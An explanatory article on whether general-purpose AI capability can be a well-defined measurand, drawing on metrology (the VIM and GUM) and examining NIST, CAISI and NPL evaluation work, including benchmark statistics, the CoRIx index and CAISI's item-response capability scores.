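# Measuring general-purpose AI without a defined measurand

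## What a measurand is and why general-purpose AI comes without one

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists maintain the standards for the metre and the kilogram, calibrate the instruments that factories and hospitals depend on, and work out how far to trust a reading. Governments, companies and buyers now want measurements of how capable general-purpose AI systems are. General-purpose AI means a model or product, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, including ones nobody listed in advance. Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and other groups combine those scores into rankings. A metrologist would first ask what quantity such a number measures. The usual answer, "capability", does not yet define that quantity.

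### The measurand

The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, defines a *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition had "particular quantity subject to measurement". The change matters because the quantity that acts on an instrument is often not the one its user wants to know. For example, a voltmeter draws a little current from a battery, which lowers the voltage it displays. A user who wants the voltage of the undisturbed battery has to calculate it from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter, and can do so only after deciding which of the two voltages is the measurand.

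In the notes to the entry, JCGM asks for the kind of quantity, such as length or voltage, and a description of the state of the body, substance or phenomenon that carries it. The committee's handbook on uncertainty is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM after its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. The GUM states that every measurement begins with a specification of the measurand, the method and the procedure. This means somebody must specify the object, the property and the conditions. For some quantities, such as hardness, they must also specify the procedure, because the number's meaning depends on it.

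### Definitional uncertainty

The GUM's own illustration is a steel bar about one metre long. Asking for its length to the nearest micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) gets no single answer until somebody names a temperature, because steel expands as it warms. A typical steel grows by about 11.5 millionths of its length per kelvin, a step of the same size as a degree Celsius. Between a workshop at 20 °C and another at 25 °C, the bar gains

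1 m × (11.5 × 10⁻⁶ per K) × 5 K = 57.5 × 10⁻⁶ m,

or about 58 micrometres. Two laboratories with perfect instruments could report lengths that far apart and both be right. A better ruler would not help them, since neither has misread anything.

Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the measurand's definition. JCGM treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand, and notes that changing the detail in the definition changes the definitional uncertainty. The GUM uses an older name, "intrinsic" uncertainty.

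Ordinary error, by contrast, can be corrected, but only once the definition specifies a temperature. Suppose it specifies 20 °C and the bar is in a room at 23 °C. The bar is then about 35 micrometres longer than the length the definition refers to, and a technician subtracts the difference. Some doubt remains about the thermometer and the exact expansion rate of that piece of steel, but spending more money can reduce it.

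The physics of steel gives no reason to prefer 20 °C as a reference temperature. Doiron's history of the convention, *20 °C* (2007), describes the various standard temperatures used earlier and the efforts of C. E. Johansson, who made precision gauge blocks, to cater for them. Industry has defined an object's length as its length at 20 °C only since 1931. The GUM's example uses 25 °C, and either temperature works if everyone knows which is being used.

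According to JCGM, the required accuracy determines how complete a measurand's definition must be. The definition of a bar's length needs to specify the temperature and air pressure, and perhaps how the bar is supported, if the length is required to the nearest micrometre, but none of these if it is required only to the nearest millimetre. A temperature difference of less than a tenth of a kelvin changes the length by one micrometre, while a change of one millimetre takes about 87 kelvin, far more than the temperature in a workshop varies. Whether a quantity is well defined therefore depends on how the number will be used. This matters for AI because some users want only a rough ordering, while others want a threshold that triggers legal duties.

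In a second GUM example, which is closer to the problem with AI, the measurand is the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. A technician closes a micrometer on the sheet, corrects for temperature and for the slight compression the instrument causes, and obtains a good value. The thickness at another spot would have been different but would have satisfied the definition equally well, because the definition named no spot. JCGM's partial remedy is to measure at many places and use the spread to estimate the definitional uncertainty. Reducing that uncertainty requires defining the measurand more completely. Laboratories working from a loose definition can be expected to disagree about what is ostensibly one quantity.

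JCGM (2008) lists incomplete definition of the measurand first among the practical sources of uncertainty. Unrepresentative sampling, where the sample does not represent the measurand as defined, is third. The two faults are easy to confuse in AI testing. More or better items will fix a test that samples badly from a well-defined set of tasks, but they won't help if nobody has defined the set, because the items then have nothing to represent.

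### Comparing results

Two people with the same definition still need a way to compare their results, and traceability provides it. JCGM's *metrological traceability* defines it as a property of a result that is related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. For example, an inspector checks a grocer's scale with test weights, a laboratory has calibrated those weights against better ones, and the chain continues up to a national standard for the kilogram. The reference at the top can be the practical realisation of a unit, a measurement standard or an agreed measurement procedure. NIST, the national measurement institute of the United States, has adopted the VIM's definition and leaves other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results. JCGM warns that a traceable result may still be too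 uncertain for its purpose or contain a mistake.

Repeatability and reproducibility both concern agreement among repeated results. Stepping on a bathroom scale three times in a minute tests its repeatability, which JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* ties to the same procedure, operators, instrument and place over a short period. Stepping on scales at home, at a gym and at a clinic tests reproducibility, because the place, the operator and the instrument all change. A scale that always reads two kilograms heavy has excellent repeatability, and only comparison with other scales reveals the error. For reproducibility, JCGM says the specification should list what changed and what stayed the same, as far as is practical.

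Numbers also differ in what anyone may do with them. A draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, distinguishes quantities by the comparisons they allow, and has entries for ordinal, interval and ratio quantities. Nominal properties are not quantities in this scheme. They have a separate chapter, and the draft's term for determining them is "examination", where for quantities it is "measurement". Each of the four has its own kind of scale:

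- On a **nominal** scale the values are only labels. Bus route 40 is a different route from bus route 20, and neither is more of anything.
- An **ordinal** scale adds order. A patient who rates a pain at four has it worse than at two, but not twice as badly, and the step from one to two need not equal the step from four to five.
- On an **interval** scale differences have meaning. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, though 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.
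- A **ratio** scale has a true zero, so that two kilograms of flour really is twice one kilogram.

Metrologists have long been uneasy about ordinal quantities. The third edition of JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* lists pain scores as an example, alongside Rockwell hardness, the octane number of petrol and the Richter scale, and states that differences and ratios among the values of such quantities have no physical meaning. While preparing the fourth edition, the drafters reconsidered whether to call these properties quantities, and kept both the name and the position that they can be measured. By that standard, a trustworthy ranking of AI models would still count as measurement, even with no unit and no meaningful distances between ranks.

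These scales are easy to confuse when interpreting benchmark scores. Counts of correct answers are on a ratio scale, so a model that answers sixty questions correctly has answered twice as many as one that answers thirty. Whether it has twice the capability, or any more capability at all, depends on what the questions represent.

### A fully specified AI measurand

Some properties of AI systems easily meet the metrologist's standard. For example, some face-matching software compares a traveller with a passport photograph. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares the two lists and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, T, and treats two photographs as a match if their score reaches T.

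Two kinds of mistake are possible, and each has a rate:

- False non-match rate at T = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs.
- False match rate at T = different-person pairs scoring T or above ÷ all different-person pairs.

Neither rate means much alone, because an operator who lowers the threshold far enough will never turn away a genuine traveller but will admit every impostor. Evaluators therefore choose a false match rate, such as one in a million, find the threshold that produces it on a fixed set of images, and report the false non-match rate at that threshold. NIST publishes figures of this form in its face recognition evaluations.

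Suppose a test uses one photograph of each of 10,000 people, which gives about 50 million different-person pairs. For a false match rate of one in a million, the tester sets the threshold so that about 50 of those pairs wrongly pass. If the test also includes a million same-person pairs and 2,500 of them fall below that threshold, the false non-match rate is 2,500 in a million, or 0.25%.

The result has everything a definition has to fix. The object is one version of one piece of software. The property is a proportion of same-person pairs, measured on a ratio scale. The conditions are the image set and the false match rate, and the procedure includes details like how to count a photograph in which the software finds no face. Another laboratory with the same software and images should get the same figure. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from familiar sources, such as the finite number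 of pairs and the occasional photograph labeled with the wrong name.

This precision makes the result narrow, because the 0.25% was measured only on those images. An airport with poor lighting and older passport photographs has a different measurand, and the 0.25% can be used there only if somebody shows that the two sets of images are alike in the ways that matter. The phrase "accuracy of the face matcher" is incomplete without a threshold and an image set, just as the length of a bar is incomplete without a temperature. For the face matcher, though, everybody knows which details are missing and how to supply them.

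### What the definition of general-purpose AI leaves open

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known legal definition of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" regardless of how its provider places it on the market, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition doesn't list the tasks, specify how many make a wide range, or set a standard for competence. A list of tasks would work badly in law because it would soon be out of date and developers could design around it. The definition's purpose is to establish which companies have which duties, and it can do that without specifying a measurand.

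Further on, the same Act does need something like a quantity, because it places heavier duties on models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these by comparison with the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. Training computation is countable, at least in principle, and the Act sets a numerical threshold for it but none for capability itself.

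For "the capability of this model", a tester can fill in the object and the test conditions on the metrologist's list, though both take some care. A company may sell one underlying model inside several products with different instructions and tools, so the tester has to name the version and the configuration. The test conditions (the prompt, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the grader) are tedious to record and may change the result a great deal, but a laboratory can state them, and a community can agree on reference values, as industry did for temperature in 1931.

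The property is harder to define. If capability is something like the share of tasks a model can do, someone has to choose the tasks and their proportions. Suppose model A succeeds at 90% of programming tasks and 50% of legal drafting tasks, and model B at 60% and 80%. With equal weights, both average 70%. If programming counts double, A leads by 77% to 67%, and if drafting counts double, B leads by 73% to 63%. All of these averages are correct. A larger test or more careful grading will not settle which model is more capable, because the answer depends on how capability is defined.

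The GUM's remedy for the sheet of material was to measure at many places and report the spread. This works because the sheet has edges and a technician can spread the measurements evenly over its surface. The tasks that people might give a general-purpose system have no known boundary, and there is no agreement on what it would mean to sample them evenly. Testers can compute the spread over the tasks they chose, but that figure need not be close to the definitional uncertainty of general capability, which may have no definite size until somebody restricts the tasks.

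Some comparisons are still useful without a defined measurand. If one model does better than another on practically every task tried, no choice of weights for the tasks will reverse the models' order. The missing definition starts to matter when the models are close, when their strengths differ, or when a contract or law attaches consequences to a particular value.

Metrology's committees have only begun to consider AI. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a workshop that the working group responsible for the GUM held in November 2025, with four presentations by experts from national measurement institutes. The participants wanted a shared terminology for metrologists and AI researchers. They also saw value in using metrological principles to assure the quality of AI data and results, and thought uncertainty was relevant to AI classification tasks. The points listed in the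 minutes do not include a definition of capability.

This raises the questions of whether open-ended capability can be a measurand at all, and whether testers lose what matters if they break it up into many narrow tests, each as well specified as the face matcher's error rate. The second question matters in practice because people buy general-purpose systems partly for tasks that no one has tested. Exact results on a thousand listed tasks might predict performance on the unlisted ones very well, or hardly at all.

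General-purpose AI may have no measurand. "Capability" would then be a convenient word for a loose collection of facts, and testers should report only what a system did on a given test.

Another possibility is that general-purpose AI has many measurands. The GUM already allows for this. Where a phenomenon has no essentially unique value, the GUM treats the measurands as the set of quantities needed to describe it. A model would have a profile of results, each with its own uncertainty, and readers who wanted a single figure would have to choose and defend their own weights.

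The remaining possibility is to construct a single measurand. A committee or a statistical procedure would fix the tasks, the conditions and the rule for combining results. For official purposes, capability would be defined as the result, much as petrol's octane number is defined by the test used to measure it. The definitional uncertainty could then be small, but the measurand's makers would still have to show construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures the concept it is said to measure.

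## What national measurement institutes do when asked to measure general-purpose AI

A national measurement institute is the public body that keeps a country's measurement standards. Several institutes now also test AI systems or advise others on testing them, and NIST in the United States has published the most. Documents from NIST and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in the United Kingdom show how people trained to define quantities handle systems with no fixed task. They usually narrow the question to something they can define, such as accuracy on a known set of questions. NIST has also combined many narrow results into one number, which it called capability.

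### NIST's earlier position and its open questions

NIST began evaluating AI in the late 1960s, with automated fingerprint identification, and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a workshop draft, the planning team doubted that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI, because applications and settings vary too much and each system has many properties that somebody might want to measure. The team planned to specify the property for each evaluation, describe the metric and the method, and focus on the applications that most needed measurement.

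The team's glossary defines an AI system as a trained system "that can be applied to a specific AI task". A metric is roughly a function that turns a system's outputs into numbers or categories, and a measurement is the application of a metric to a system by a stated method. The glossary has no entry for the measurand. This omission matters little for a fingerprint matcher, because the task already determines which outputs to collect and what counts as an error. A chatbot doesn't fit the definition of an AI system, because its buyers keep choosing tasks for it long after testing ends.

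The team encountered a version of the weighting problem when it considered trustworthiness. It called trustworthiness complex because it has components such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and contextual because the importance of each depends on where the system operates. NIST planned to work on the components one at a time.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the most capable commercial models. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, says that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured" and do even less to establish validity. One of its examples is a developer who cites a model's accuracy at answering mathematics problems as evidence that the model is good at mathematical reasoning. The accuracy is a definite quantity, but the claim about reasoning also needs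 evidence of construct validity.

Several of their open questions concern the gap between narrow tests and general ability. They ask how far results in one domain carry over to another, how well measures of general problem solving predict performance on specific tasks, and how practitioners can compare or combine the results of different evaluations. They also ask how to distinguish a system's best or worst performance from its average reliability. These can differ even on a single task. For example, a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts looks useful only to somebody who can check the answers.

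CAISI has since drafted guidance on particular kinds of evaluation. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that covers only automated benchmarks for language models and agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). The first of the draft's three stages is to define the evaluation's objective, which NIST lets the evaluator choose. A later draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns what people achieve with AI compared with what they achieve without it ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's pages now use in place of "AI").

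### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The most exact definitions NIST has offered for language models are in a report of February 2026, NIST AI 800-3. Evaluators usually report one percentage, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answered correctly. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, point out that this percentage can be an estimate of either of two quantities:

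- **Benchmark accuracy** is the model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
- **Generalized accuracy** is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

The estimate may be the same in both cases, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model attempts each one ten times. It solves half of the questions every time and each of the others 40% of the time. Its mean score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70.

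For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from luck in the attempts. The 50 questions that the model always solves contribute none. On each of the others, a single attempt has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the average of ten attempts has a variance of 0.024. The standard error of the mean score is

√(50 × 0.024) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.011.

For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are themselves a sample, and another 100 would have contained a different mix of easy and hard ones. The model's success rate on each question is 0.3 above or below the mean, which gives a variance of 0.09 between questions. Luck in the attempts adds 0.012, averaged over all the questions. The standard error is

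√((0.09 + 0.012) ÷ 100) ≈ 0.032.

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.68 to 0.72 for benchmark accuracy and from about 0.64 to 0.76 for generalized accuracy. With 1,000 attempts per question, the standard error would fall to about 0.001 for benchmark accuracy but only to 0.030 for generalized accuracy. The tester would need more questions to reduce the error for generalized accuracy much further.

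Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. In the example this gives 0.032, which is right for generalized accuracy but almost three times too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the study, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A rival model that scored 0.75 with a similar pattern of results would be ahead by about three standard errors on these 100 questions. Over the wider population of questions, its lead would be only about one standard error if the tester treated the two results as independent. Both conclusions are correct, but a buyer needs to know which quantity the tester meant to use either one.

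The report's main statistical tool is the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which other fields have long used. In a simple version, each AI model has a latent capability θ, meaning one that the analyst infers from results and does not observe directly, and each question has an effect u, which is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, then

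log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = θ + u.

The GLMM is "mixed" because it treats θ as a fixed number and u as a random draw from a population of questions, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. "Generalized" means that the model handles outcomes like right and wrong instead of a continuous quantity, and is unrelated to generalized accuracy. The analyst fits θ and the spread of u to all the attempts together, then averages p over the population of questions to get generalized accuracy. With θ = 1, a model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (u = 0). If u has a standard deviation of 2, the model's generalized accuracy is about 65%. The same latent capability therefore gives different accuracies in different populations of questions.

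Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave estimates similar to those from plain averaging, but with narrower intervals. This added precision depends on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, some of which analysts can check against the data. The method also showed that chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' answers.

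Equal averages can also hide different behaviour. A group of models averaged about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which has logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. NIST found that the models performed more consistently across repeated attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the logical arguments, but that their performance varied more between questions. In an extreme case, one model would always solve the same 83 questions out of 100 and never the other 17, while another would solve each question 83% of the time. Asking the second model several times and taking the most common answer would probably raise its score, but doing the same with the first model would not change its score.

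NIST AI 800-3 defines two measurands, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, where evaluators had reported one ambiguous number. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the benchmark, and its definitional uncertainty is small if the tester also records the prompt, the settings and the grader. Generalized accuracy covers all similar questions, and its definitional uncertainty is larger because it is unclear which questions count as similar. The makers of GPQA-Diamond, for example, kept only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Similar questions are those that the same kind of writers might have produced and that might have passed the same filter. Nobody can list that population, and the benchmark's questions are not a random sample of it.

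Neither figure covers tasks from which the tester drew no sample. Suppose the 100 questions in the example were science questions, and a patent firm expects half of its use to be questions of that kind and half to be drafting claims. If x is the model's success rate at drafting, the firm's overall success rate will be

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × x.

The test places no limit on x, so the result could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85. Adding thousands of science questions would make the 0.70 extremely precise but would hardly change this range. Only a sample of drafting tasks, or evidence that success at science questions predicts success at drafting, would narrow it.

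### Testing applications in context

In its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST tests applications built on AI models and includes the people who use them. The pilot, ARIA 0.1, concerned contextual robustness, which NIST (2025) defines as a system's ability to maintain its performance under a variety of circumstances, including real-world settings and users' expectations. The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel information.

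NIST tested at three levels. Model testing used a fixed script of prompts, red teaming had people try to make the application break its rules, and field testing had people use it as they might in ordinary life. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers step by step into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), on which a higher score means more risk and the maximum is 10. It published one example for each scenario:

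| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In every row the combined score equals the highest of the three results. If NIST had averaged them, application C would have scored 4.16. Taking the highest makes sense because an application that fails badly in one setting can do harm there however well it does elsewhere. But this choice is part of what the index means, so CoRIx, like an octane number, is a method-defined quantity, one fixed by the procedure used to measure it. The 6.30 comes from model testing, for which NIST's script had only eight prompts, all about cooking hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

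NIST warns that the three example scores are not comparable, because each belongs to a different application and task. It plans to work on weighting the components and on carrying measurement uncertainty through to the final score. Human testers make the index more realistic, and they rate how helpful, complete and satisfying the answers are, which a set of exam questions can't capture. But the index doesn't allow comparison between tasks, which is most of what a buyer of a general-purpose system would want.

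The scenarios also stood in for more serious ones, with TV spoilers representing other information that an application should withhold, such as personal data or dangerous instructions. An application that withholds spoilers may still disclose a customer's address, and the pilot's scores do not show whether it would. NIST's glossary for the pilot defines "capability" as the expected functionality of a submitted application. That definition works for a meal planner, but a general-purpose model has no complete list of expected functions.

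NIST's newer testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, also keeps to particular fields. It opened on 27 July 2026, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a way to grade models in selected areas. The first are quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers and other experts can contribute original datasets with tasks attached, and NIST tests leading models on them. Developers can submit their own models separately. NIST withholds the datasets from developers so that the test questions don't end up in training data and inflate the scores.

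This arrangement lets people who know a field define the task. A genomics laboratory can specify which errors matter in its own work better than a general testing office could. Keeping the questions secret protects the scores but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the questions represent the field. The range of fields depends on who contributes data, so an average across the platform would partly reflect which experts had volunteered. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) follows the same approach, and NIST designed it so evaluators could adapt it to each application.

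### CAISI's single number for overall capability

CAISI went further towards a single measure when it evaluated Chinese models, because it had to say how far behind American models they were overall. It reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In May 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), was about eight months behind the most capable models available.

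CAISI calculated the gap from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the version CAISI chose, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI gave equal weight to each benchmark within a domain and to each of five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then expressed θ on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14, times the odds. By this formula, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half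 the time. CAISI arrived at the figure of eight months by comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models of known release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

Some of the underlying scores, in percent, are less tidy. Opus 4.6 is a model from Anthropic:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
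| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
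| **Overall estimate** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

GPT-5.5 equals or beats DeepSeek V4 Pro on all nine benchmarks, so no weighting of them would put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 199 points behind Opus 4.6 overall but scores higher on four of the nine, by small margins that may partly be chance. Someone who cared only about mathematics and science could reasonably rank DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 or slightly above it. CAISI's order for these two models depends on counting cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning as three-fifths of capability.

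The formula also assumes that one number, θ, governs a model's chances on every kind of task. Results on the two software benchmarks cast some doubt on this. SWE-Bench Verified is public, while PortBench is a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scores about the same on both, 81% and 78%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 74% on SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on PortBench. DeepSeek's model may be better at one kind of programming, or its training data may have included material from the public test. A single overall score cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have different consequences for a buyer.

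CAISI reported a 95% interval of ±28 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that interval was calculated from one set of benchmarks and does not include the effect of choosing another. DeepSeek's own selection put the model level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. The gap was therefore about two months on DeepSeek's benchmarks and eight on CAISI's. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary error, if public tests overstated what the model can do. The rest is definitional uncertainty, because the two sets of benchmarks represent different ideas of capability. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards well against choosing tests to suit a conclusion but doesn't establish that "capability" means performance in these domains, weighted equally.

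The basket of benchmarks has also changed. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again reported "overall capabilities" for a Chinese open-weight model, this time from 15 benchmarks. The 15 that the report names include ExploitBench, a newer cybersecurity test, but not ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the May table. The two reports therefore used the same name for differently defined quantities. CAISI had practical reasons to keep updating the basket, since leading models were already scoring 95% or more on most of the mathematics tests, and tests can't separate models that all score near the top. Freezing the basket keeps the measurand constant, but only works until the tests no longer separate the best models. An institute that revises its basket instead has to show that old and new values are comparable.

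For GLM-5.2, CAISI also fitted a separate estimate for cybersecurity alone. The model, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capabilities and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity, the domain that security officials probably care about most. Reporting both figures takes little extra effort and lets readers see how much the overall figure depends on its mix of domains.

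CAISI specifies the conditions of its tests much more exactly than the property they are meant to measure. It fixed the software that turned each model into an agent and set a budget for each task in weighted tokens (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). It tested the capabilities of American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores. It also disclosed that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and it said the likely reasons were differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. Another laboratory could reproduce much of this work from the published settings, apart from the private tests.

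CAISI's narrower cybersecurity results come closest to the face matcher's error rate. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw, and tries to build an attack that exploits it. The test covers 41 flaws and uses 16 markers to record how far each attack got. The score is the percentage of available markers the model reached. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2, with standard errors of about one point. NIST used the same test in its preliminary results on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July 2026. The score has a definite meaning, but it covers attacks on only one piece of software, so an official who wants to know about attacks on power stations needs further evidence.

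The public knows less about the tests the US government may rely on most. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it had finalized in August. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework defines any quantity for capability.

### Agreement between countries and the British programme

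Governments are also trying to agree on methods. CAISI founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science in November 2024. Its ten members are the European Union and government bodies from countries including Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the network published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI capabilities. It then published a best-practice document in July 2026, and its members have run joint testing exercises. Shared practices should make results from different countries easier to reproduce and compare, but two institutes that apply the same practices to different tasks can still disagree about which model is more capable.

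NPL has approached AI through traditional metrology. Its position paper, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, proposes applying the concepts of uncertainty, traceability and data quality to AI, and offering a service that provides confidence in "specific aspects of" AI systems. NPL chose medicine and manufacturing for its first examples. Its European projects have included the automated analysis of heart rhythms, image-based detection of disease in mammograms, uncertainty in data from wearable devices, and pollen classification.

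The institute's existing skills apply directly to all these tasks. An electrocardiogram records voltage over time, so a laboratory can trace the data through calibrated instruments to the standards for the volt and the second. Cardiologists still have to decide which rhythms are abnormal, and their disagreements add uncertainty, but everybody knows what the software is supposed to detect. A chatbot's test score has no comparable chain of calibrations. In principle, an agreed measurement procedure could replace the standard at the top of the chain, as JCGM allows. The institutes would then have to agree on the tasks, weights and grading, and the position paper defines no such procedure for general capability.

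NPL also thinks institutes would be unwise to compete with large technology companies or to run algorithms on a large scale. It would leave the continuing certification of AI products to regulators and specialised bodies, and it expects most institutes to need partners to study AI's social effects. It admits that metrology's thoroughness makes it hard to keep up with AI development. This narrower scope lets NPL deliver results that a hospital or manufacturer can defend to a regulator. It is less helpful to a government department choosing a chatbot for 50,000 staff, because they will use it for tasks that nobody has specified.

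The UK government has since asked NPL to do broader work. In January, NPL (2026) announced a new Centre for AI Measurement. The contract notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before tax for the four years from April 2026. The duties listed there include research on evaluation and performance measures "with a focus on highly capable AI systems". In September, NPL opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems the Centre should take up first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explained that besides the test result, a prospective user needs to know the test conditions, the uncertainty and how far the result applies in the user's own setting.

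The Centre officially launched on 10 November 2026. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists "methods for defining what is being measured" as part of its work, alongside quantifying uncertainty and gathering evidence of how systems perform in practice. The launch programme included two talks by NPL scientists on measurement protocols for AI. A protocol for software that reads mammograms can specify the patients, the scanners and the kinds of error that count. For the highly capable systems in the contract, the Centre will first have to decide whether to write a separate protocol for each use or propose a rule for combining them.

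## Conceptual arguments over whether capability can be a quantity

A rule for combining test results would give NPL's new Centre a number, but that number would be a measurement only if it were the value of some quantity. Researchers disagree about whether capability is a quantity. Mathematical reasoning is a good case for comparing their positions because CAISI's researchers used it to show how a claim can go beyond a test score. In an example from *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Suppose an engineering firm is deciding from that result whether to let the system check its structural calculations. Nobody disputes the 75% score, but researchers disagree about whether it measures anything besides performance on those 20 problems.

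### Benchmarks without a population

One argument is that no benchmark can represent a general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) criticises the small set of influential benchmarks that AI researchers treat as milestones towards flexible, general systems. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. The rooms hold odd categories of objects, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Benchmark makers likewise pick a finite number of tasks from particular contexts, often because the data were convenient, and leave out the rest.

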